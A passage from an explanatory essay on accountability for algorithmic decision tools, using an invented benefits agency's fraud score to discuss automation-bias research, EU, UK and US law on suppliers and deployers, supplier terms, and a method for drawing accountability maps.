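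### Whether accountability makes people check the tool

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe ethicists' worry that officials will rely too much on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. Yet many people propose accountability as a way to reduce uncritical reliance. That idea goes back to research on automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

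In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They counted omission errors, in which the student missed a problem because the aid gave no alert, and commission errors, in which the student followed the aid although more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors than students who did not expect to justify anything. Having to justify other parts of the task did not have the same effect. The caseworker may be no more likely to check the score if her manager asks only how many investigations she opened this week.

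Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock had reached a similar conclusion in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments on judgement in general. They found that only some forms of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. This is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached the decision than in its result.

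People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear when they know its views. A caseworker who knows that her manager trusts the score can satisfy him by agreeing with it, so being accountable to him could make her rely on it more. The manager would do better to keep his opinion of the score to himself and ask what she found in the file.

In psychology, accountability usually means pressure to justify a judgement or decision, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. This is narrower than Bovens's definition, because an experimenter who promises to ask questions afterwards can rarely do much about a bad answer. Wilkins observes in an Arizona State University thesis that most of this research is about people dealing with other people and that surprisingly little concerns automation.

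The effect also seems harder to produce in professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids. Telling pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among both students and commercial pilots.

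This kind of association does not show that feeling accountable makes people careful. A pilot may both check her instruments and feel accountable because she is conscientious. Pilots already work under licences, inspections and the risk of dying in a crash, so an experimenter's questions probably add little pressure. If so, announcing another review of the caseworker's files may have less effect than a similar announcement had on students, unless the review changes what she thinks her job is.

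There is little direct evidence about accountability and current AI systems. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that performance pressure improved people's decisions with AI advice, but people can feel pressure to perform well without having to explain their decisions to anyone. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment due to run until December 2027, should provide more direct evidence. Its participants predict demand for a product with or without an AI tool, and the researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

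### From online participants to professionals

Almost everyone in the experiments on blame read a short story on a screen. As Xi and Shroff point out about the radiology study, participants had fewer details than real jurors would. They did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. They also knew that the patient had been harmed and, in the radiology stories, that the radiologist had been wrong. None of those stories included a radiologist who rightly overruled a false alarm, so these studies can't measure how much credit people would give her.

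The questions also limited whom participants could blame. Jurors judged only the doctor, and the only alternatives on the sliders were an AI, an adviser or a colleague. None of these experiments let onlookers blame the hospital that bought the tool or the company that designed it, so they cannot show whether the public would blame a caseworker more than the supplier. Faas and colleagues did ask about the developer, but they asked the people overseeing the drone, whose own part in the crash may have affected their answers.

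Professionals may also judge differently from the public. In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, German physicians rated the doctor's decisions about 0.7 points more reasonable than the American public did, and German laypeople were the strictest of the three groups. The physicians came from four university hospitals and, as Tacconelli and colleagues note, may lack the courtroom experience of court-appointed experts. If doctors in Germany become cautious from reading about American juries, their caution may therefore be misplaced.

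People's feelings about a decision tool can change as they use it. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews with radiologists in Britain's National Health Service before and after their hospitals introduced software that prioritises chest X-rays. Beforehand, liability was their main ethical and legal concern. Some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overruling it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. An experiment with only one session on a simulated drone would not detect such a change.

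Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* differed on who would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One expected that it was "still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. Interviews like these show what some professionals expect, but they don't measure how often professionals check a tool when unobserved.

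Participants in the drone experiment also had no job to lose and made ten decisions, whereas the agency's software flags 650 claims a month. To study its own staff more directly, the agency could add test files with known errors, such as duplicate wages, to the normal queue and tell half of its caseworkers in advance that a reviewer will ask for their reasons. It could then compare how many errors each half caught to see whether accountability changed how they used the score.

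## How laws and contracts divide accountability between supplier, organisation and user

The claimant with the rent arrears wants someone to answer for her suspended payments. What she can demand depends on where she lives and which action she complains about, because each law covers only some of the actions behind her investigation. The agency is invented and belongs to no particular country, so this section can apply European, British and American rules to it in turn.

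| Law | Who answers | To which forum | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The supplier | The national authority that polices product rules | Designing a tool that people can oversee |
| EU AI Act | The agency | The same authority, and the claimant when she asks for an explanation | Putting competent staff in charge of the tool, and explaining its role |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | The data protection authority and the courts | Leaving a decision to a machine, and explaining its logic |
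| UK data protection law | The same party | The UK regulator and courts | Providing safeguards when no human had a meaningful part in the decision |
| UK public law | The agency | A court that reviews official decisions | Knowing enough to decide |
| US employment discrimination law | The employer, and perhaps the supplier as its agent | A federal court | Screening out job applicants unlawfully |
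| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A civil court | Injury or damage from a defective product |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud-scoring system that leads an agency to suspend payments probably belongs on this list, though the supplier could argue that looking for fraud is a different purpose from judging eligibility.

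The score stays on the list even if a caseworker signs the decision. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool's intended purpose as the only relevant factor. The Act does exempt some listed tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment, and the supplier itself judges whether its tool qualifies. But no tool that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or finances, so a fraud score counts as profiling.

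Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for her own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The caseworker's screen, which shows a score and two buttons, lets her override a flag but gives her little help in interpreting it. The supplier must also provide instructions that state the tool's accuracy. These should say that four in every ten people flagged are honest, and ideally warn that this share rises where fraud is rarer.

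Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency must also follow the supplier's instructions, make sure any data it controls suit the purpose, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A caseworker who has four minutes per file and whose manager reopens every claim she closes would lack the support and authority the article requires.

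Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that most of Article 26 requires care rather than results. The agency must set up monitoring, but it does not have to guarantee that no claimant will be harmed. They also warn that a regulator can check that the training and paperwork are complete without judging whether either makes the tool safer. None of these duties binds the caseworker personally. If she approves flags without reading them, she answers to the agency, which answers to the authority.

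Under Article 86, the claimant herself can ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on a high-risk tool's output affects her significantly and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a person signed it. The supplier does not have to reply to her. She could learn that she scored 78 and that the wage records disagreed with her claim, but the article does not clearly require anyone to justify a cut-off of 70.

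Anyone can complain to the authority about a breach of the Act, but the Act gives the claimant no compensation. A company that breaches Article 14 or 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency may risk much less than its supplier.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools on the Annex III list. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk tools, and the rule that makes a listed tool high-risk is in Chapter III. An agency could therefore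 argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

Tools already in use may be exempt for longer. Under the amended transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk tool that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, this rule covers every duty the Act places on them, including the duty to explain. The invented agency already has its score, so its claimants could have to wait until 2030 for an explanation under the Act.

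### When producing a score counts as deciding

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, regardless of those dates. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a statute authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. An agency with a caseworker would naturally argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

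The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) made it harder for a supplier to reply that its customers make the decisions. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

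The judges wanted to close a gap in accountability. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, it would have to explain the score without knowing how it worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

Caseworkers at the benefits agency investigate every claim that the software flags, which looks like strong reliance even though a caseworker clicks each time. But the SCHUFA ruling would not necessarily make the supplier answerable. SCHUFA calculated scores from data it held and sold the scores. If the agency runs the purchased software on its own claims, it produces the score and so makes the automated decision itself. It would then need a statute that authorises such decisions and protects the people they affect.

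A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), settled much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

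The benefits agency could meet that standard by telling the claimant which wage figures the software used and that her score would have been below 70 without the duplicate month. Lima and colleagues worry that such explanations make the affected person look responsible. The ruling also doesn't require the agency to explain why it prefers a cutoff of 70 to one of 80.

The court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally refused access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The claimant may never see the secret part herself, but an authority or court will examine it. Eric Loomis did not get such a review when a judge in Wisconsin used his COMPAS score.

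### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, adds that tighter restrictions remain for special category data, such as health information.

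Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C gives the person affected information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

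The claimant's rights therefore depend on what the caseworker did during her four minutes with the file. The claimant loses the four safeguards if the caseworker read the wage records and formed a view, but has them if the caseworker only clicked. The claimant was not in the room, so she cannot easily prove that the caseworker only clicked. An agency may be tempted to pay somebody to click and call that involvement. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, so they could look at the caseworker's conduct and disregard the score's influence on her.

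Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule covers officials who sign off a recommendation. It comes from a 1976 ruling about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to help. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

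In Huq's view, when an official relies substantially on an AI recommendation, the authority must check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The more it relies on the system, the more it must find out. The benefits agency would have to compare the supplier's promise that six in ten flags are right with its own results, in which only one in four is right.

The duty is limited because the authority itself decides how far to inquire, as the High Court explained in a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can cope, because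 once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. That argument is plausible for a score that leads to 650 investigations a month, but it would be harder to make for one that caseworkers glance at and often ignore.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their duty to consider equality when they used live facial recognition, because they had never checked whether the purchased software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of how it had trained the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty, which they could not delegate.

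Public law can also make the agency answer for the design of a screen. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that if a statute lets an official choose among several responses, an organisation unlawfully restricts the official's discretion by allowing them only to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose the law allows the caseworker to ask for payslips, telephone the claimant or investigate without stopping payments. The supplier's two buttons would hide those options, and the agency would have to defend the design in court.

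Benefit claimants also have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. Choosing whom to investigate may not be a decision they can appeal, in which case the explanation could cover the final outcome and leave out the score.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts have considered whether people rejected through a decision tool can hold its supplier directly accountable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

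Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. But American employment discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue his claim on that basis, because he alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday by letting it decide whom to reject and whom to advance. She distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts a list. In her view, treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could severely weaken anti-discrimination law. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

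In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The 2024 ruling assumed Mobley's allegations were true and decided only that a supplier could be liable as an agent if he proved them.

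These statutes protect workers and job applicants, so a benefits claimant could not rely on them, but Lin's distinction is useful elsewhere. The fraud score does more than apply the agency's criteria, because the supplier decided what counts as fraud. Agency law can also make a supplier liable for discrimination in an employer's hiring, but the employer remains liable too.

### Paying for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it includes software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid this liability to the injured person.

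A patient injured by defective dosing software could therefore sue the company that made it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It would do little for the benefits claimant, because it does not cover purely financial loss, such as her £600 of arrears, or treat discrimination by itself as damage.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant with a financial loss therefore has to rely on national law or the GDPR.

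Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of data protection rules, which include a duty to keep personal data accurate. If several organisations that handled the data are responsible for the same damage, each owes the person the full amount, and one that pays it can recover the others' shares from them. The claimant could collect £600 from the agency, which could then seek the tax authority's share for the duplicate wages. A supplier that only sold the software and never handled her data would not share this liability, so whether it pays anything depends largely on its contract with the agency.

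### What suppliers' terms say

Suppliers' standard terms usually favour the supplier. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The documents commonly gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. For example, GitHub's terms require Copilot users to make sure that its suggestions infringe nobody's rights. Anthropic limits its total liability to a sum based on what the customer has paid, or $100 if that is more. Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain losses they cause the company.

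The terms differ in how much risk they transfer. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against legal claims over output, but withdraws it if the customer ignored or disabled the relevant safety features. Treude points out that users remain responsible even when a tool plans and carries out many steps by itself. Terms written for a programmer who checks each suggestion are poorly suited to that situation.

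*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in general-purpose AI services. All the terms it examined made users solely responsible for output, and none explained how users could control it. Both studies covered standard terms that customers mostly accept without discussion. A national benefits agency might negotiate better ones.

A supplier's disclaimer does not bind the claimant, who never signed it, but the agency may have to compensate her in full and recover nothing from the supplier. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, concluded that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

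### Whether the organisation should answer for everything

Data protection authorities have generally held the organisation that uses a system fully answerable. Reed and colleagues explain the reasoning that choosing to use an AI system is a decision about how to process people's data, so the organisation cannot attribute the system's actions to someone else. They report that the Dutch tax authority used a system that marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, and defended it by arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this defence.

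*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard scholars that contains the same idea. They compare AI systems to dogs, whose owners answer for them. Their example of a low-risk system with a clear owner is New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips. Under the proposal, the city would have to correct that advice and compensate anyone it harmed, even though nobody at City Hall had written it.

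When the agency is fully responsible, the claimant has one organisation to question, which is the main advantage of Bovens's corporate strategy. The agency also has a stronger reason to question its supplier than it would if it could pass the blame on.

Reed and colleagues think this places too much responsibility on the organisation. They say it may not know about a risk because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because suppliers are unaware of the risk themselves, or because the risk arises only when several companies' components work together. They add that full responsibility gives the organisation an incentive not to look for problems, the same incentive that Metcalf and colleagues describe. For example, if the benefits agency investigated a random sample of low-scoring claims, it would create a record of the frauds in that sample that the score had missed.

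They propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In the case of the duplicate wages, the tax authority contributed the error and the agency controlled the import code that could have caught it. The supplier would be accountable for failing to warn its customers if it knew that duplicates inflate scores, but for much less if it could not have known.

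The proposal is a limited guide for the benefits agency because Reed and colleagues write mainly about AI that acts without human approval. Where a tool only analyses and presents information, they think ordinary responsibility still applies and the organisation must use training and procedures to stop its staff from rubber-stamping the tool's output. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the project, although the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

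Sharing responsibility could also leave the claimant worse off. If each party owed her only its own portion, the agency could send her to the supplier and the supplier to the tax authority, which is the problem of many hands again. Reed and colleagues avoid this by keeping the organisation primarily responsible. They therefore disagree with the defenders of full responsibility mostly about whether suppliers should have duties of their own, and to whom.

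The two positions are compatible if the agency answers to the claimant for everything while the supplier answers to a regulator for what only the supplier can know or change. Article 82 of the GDPR already divides compensation in this way among organisations that handle the data, and the AI Act will separate the duties of suppliers from those of deploying organisations. It is harder to settle how far regulators can hold suppliers to account. Reed and colleagues note that many suppliers are foreign, that their governments may object, and that a company selling worldwide could face contradictory rules. They also doubt that regulators have enough expertise to analyse the information suppliers would give them.

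### Where duty and evidence come apart

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Many organisations log what they send to an outside AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced the result. Without those details, nobody can reproduce the claimant's score.

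The AI Act will help only partly. The agency will have to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, but an appeal may take longer than that. The supplier will have to keep its technical documents for ten years and show them to the authorities on request. Under the July 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the supplier for them if necessary. An equality body could therefore see the supplier's test results, while the claimant would have only the agency's explanation.

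Dun & Bradstreet built the assessment it was ordered to explain, so it could show the confidential details to a judge. A benefits agency that bought its score from a supplier may not have those details. A data protection authority can order the agency to explain the score's logic, but the order does not give the agency information that the supplier has withheld.

In British public law, missing evidence can count against the agency. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making old duties new risks* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision under the Tameside duty if they cannot explain where important data came from or how good it is. A council therefore has a reason to demand this evidence before it signs a contract.

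According to Reed and colleagues, Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to the relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. They may resist making promises about AI that acts autonomously, because they cannot predict what it will do, but access to a fraud score's version history is a smaller request. The rule does not cover benefits agencies, so the invented agency would have to negotiate that access itself.

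## How to draw an accountability map for a real decision

Before an agency can negotiate access to a supplier's records, it has to know which records it will need and who will ask for them. It can work this out with an accountability map, a table with one row for each act in a decision process. Each row lists who answers for the act, to whom, for what, by what standard, on what evidence and with what possible consequence. It is best to draw the map before signing the contract, when the organisation can still change what it buys, but an investigator can also draw one after something has gone wrong.

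### Filling in the rows

An accountability map starts with one decision about one person, such as the suspension of the claimant's payments, and works backwards. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar order to model who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI systems. It lists the people involved, then the tasks and information that daily operation depends on, then the development work behind these. In the claimant's case, the map leads from the caseworker to the score, then to the wage records, then to the agency's import code.

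An act needs its own row if a different person would have to explain it. For example, the tax authority can explain why it recorded a month's wages twice, but not why the agency failed to notice. Then fill in six cells for each act:

1. **Actor:** the person or office that could have acted differently. "The system" is never an answer. If nobody knows who it was, write "unknown".
2. **Forum:** a particular body with a right to ask. If two forums judge the act by different standards, give each its own row.
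3. **Conduct:** a question the forum could put to the actor. "Why 70 and not 80?" is better than "the cut-off".
4. **Standard:** the law, instruction, professional rule or target by which the forum will judge the answer.
5. **Record:** the document or log entry that would show what the actor did and why. It should exist before anyone complains.
6. **Consequence:** what the forum can do about a bad answer, or what somebody else can do once the forum has exposed it.

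If there is no honest entry for a cell, write "none". These gaps are often the most useful part of the map.

### Testing each row

A row can be complete on paper and still describe something that would never happen, so each row has to pass three tests.

An actor passes the control test if they had both the authority to take the decision and the capacity to understand it. You can check capacity by comparing the number of files with the hours available to review them, and authority by finding out when somebody last used that authority and what happened next.

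The record test is whether the forum can obtain the record and act on it. The simplest check is to pick a case from six months ago and request the score, the data behind it and the software version. If they arrive, the next step is to ask what the forum could change after reading them.

A row passes the consequence test if the person who would lose something is the person who could have prevented the harm. It fails if the caseworker could lose her job over a duplicate that only the developer could have caught.

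Ryan and colleagues add a list of prompt words, adapted from industrial safety reviews, for finding faults in an assignment. A task may be missing, late, duplicated, given to the wrong person or given to somebody who already has too much to do. They applied the list to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of her path each time, so it warned the safety driver too late, which made the driver's own task harder. In an accountability map, too, the cause of a failure in one row may lie in an earlier row.

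### Why a responsibility chart is not enough

Many organisations already have a RACI chart, which lists tasks and shows who is responsible for doing each one, who is accountable for its completion, whom to consult and whom to inform. *HADA* (2025) gives an example for a tool that decides on loans. Business managers own the strategy, data scientists handle the technical work, and software services issue the decisions and log them. A chart like this is useful for filling in the actor column, and it can reveal tasks that nobody has been assigned.

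"Accountable" in a RACI chart usually means that somebody inside the organisation owns the task. The benefits agency could fill in its chart completely, with the caseworker responsible for investigations, her manager accountable, the lawyers consulted and the director informed. The chart would still omit the tribunal, the standard it applies and the evidence it needs.

Adding a column for outsiders does not solve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) redraws a RACI chart to include an external layer, but that layer is accountable for nothing and consulted on nothing, although every record is ultimately meant for it. The nearest RACI category is "informed", but being informed does not give a body the right to question what it receives. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) compares several definitions of accountability and finds that all of them include a process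 and possible consequences, but a RACI chart has no column for either.

### Finding gaps inside the organisation

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, offer guidelines and a prototype digital questionnaire, VerA, for organisations that introduce decision tools. They developed both with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. A VerA user first lists everyone involved with the tool, then enters who does each of seven jobs: deciding whether to have the tool, fitting it into the organisation, developing it, using it, keeping it secure, managing its data and evaluating it. The user can also answer "nobody".

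Further questions cover who must solve problems and bear the consequences when, for example, the tool misses its targets or somebody uses it incorrectly. The user also enters who may halt the tool, change how staff use it or correct its database, and which of these people can complain to one another. VerA compares the answers and flags six kinds of problem:

- jobs that nobody does
- evaluators who also have other jobs connected with the tool
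- people who must answer for an area that is not their job
- problems for which nobody is responsible
- people who are responsible for something they have no authority to change
- missing channels for communication and complaints

The check for responsibility without authority is especially valuable because it can reveal a moral crumple zone before anyone gets hurt. Adensamer and colleagues write that responsibility "can never exceed the scope for decision-making". VerA would flag the caseworker if she bore the consequences of bad wage data but could not correct the database.

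Adensamer and colleagues planned to try VerA in real organisations, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Instead, they discussed it with academics from several fields and with representatives of Austrian employees and employers. The discussions covered whether the guidelines were practical and the tool usable, so they do not show whether an organisation using VerA finds gaps it would otherwise have missed.

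VerA also concentrates on the organisation itself. Its questions do not cover which tribunal or ombudsman may demand an explanation, or how many minutes a caseworker has for each file. Staff who have formal authority to overrule a tool can also need extra time to use it. Adensamer and colleagues describe a system at the Austrian employment service where staff must explain why they object to its suggestion, but not why they accept it. Objecting therefore leaves less time for the job seeker. When applying the control test, it helps to time both disagreeing and agreeing with the tool.

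### Finding out what the records prove

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, used 121 published documents to map accountability for four coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. The documents include product manuals, descriptions of the controls on the platforms where developers store code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use. For each event, they noted who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

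The clearest mismatch Farrag and Saber found concerns Cursor, one of the four agents. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also documents an optional feature that rates the risk of a proposed change and approves it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. Nothing in the documentation they collected distinguishes this approval from one given by a person, so an approval on file doesn't show whether the user evaluated the change.

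Similarly, none of the documents they collected for the four agents describes a record showing that the user carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. The agency's log of clicks also doesn't show whether the user carried out the required check.

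Farrag and Saber had a second person classify the checking mechanisms without seeing their labels. The two coders agreed in 12 of 13 cases on whether a mechanism holds up the work until it is checked, and in 11 of 12 on whether a person does the checking. Corrected for chance, these figures give kappas of 0.81 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.44 to 1 and from 0.28 to 1. Only 44 of the 116 cells in the full map had a second reading of any kind.

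Their claims that something was missing from the documents were much less reliable. Of eight such claims, a third coder who read all the pages refuted four, and a later audit refuted another. "None" is therefore the map entry that most needs checking by somebody who did not write it. If the agency's project team reports that no record exists of who chose 70, somebody from another department should search the minutes and emails.

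The study shows what companies publish rather than how programmers work, and it leaves out the forum, meaning the people or bodies entitled to demand an account. An agency that copied its five dimensions would still have to specify who can ask for each record.

### Deciding which records to keep

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that organisations keep records that let others review the whole decision process, an approach it calls reviewability. The approach comes from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts before anyone decides and continues through its effects. The records should therefore cover commissioning, building and testing the system, using it in individual cases, and investigating what happened. They should include human choices, such as a cut-off agreed at a team meeting, as well as technical logs.

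Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because nobody thought to write something down. This may be the simplest explanation for the missing reasons behind the cut-off of 70. They also warn against keeping and disclosing everything, because an important page can get lost among thousands of others. An incomplete record can also mislead people about where the problem lies, as the agency's log does by listing only the caseworker.

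The right record depends on the forum. The tribunal needs the wage figures and reasons in one case, the audit office needs error rates across thousands of cases, and the claimant needs a page she can understand. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied what outsiders can learn from a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, using the entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The entry described the data, the caseworkers' role, the complaints procedure and the relevant laws.

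Eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil-society groups then helped map the system around Avola. They identified hazards that the register alone did not show, including claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small, covered one tool and did not include the tool's developers. Even so, it is a good reason to invite an ombudsman or a claimants' association to help draw the map.

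*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a named person and a record for every consequential decision about AI. The proposal is mainly for the companies building the most advanced systems, but it extends to hospitals, banks and ministries that use them. The record would begin before anyone acts on the decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and eventually what happened.

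A log of events usually lacks an entry for challenges. If an analyst had warned the project team about duplicate wages, this entry would contain her warning and the team's reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep such critics' names out of the public summary to protect them. Under their process standard, ignoring a warning without a written reason would be indefensible. Like Bovens, they hold that an explanation counts as accountability only if it can have consequences.

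Putting a name on every decision is less useful when there are hundreds a month. The caseworker's name is already on all 650 flags. It matters more to name who is responsible for the few choices that determine the rest. For AI agents that run unattended, Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. The same idea suits a cut-off, which is still used to select claimants long after the people who chose it have left. If it expired every year, somebody would have to choose it again and say why.

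Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on older practices, such as auditors signing accounts, and on theories of governance. They acknowledge that the theories do not show the proposal will work.

### When the record becomes a ritual

The main objection to this approach is that keeping records changes the work, and staff may produce good records instead of good decisions. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) investigated how organisations reshape their activities to make them recordable. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with or manage algorithmic systems.

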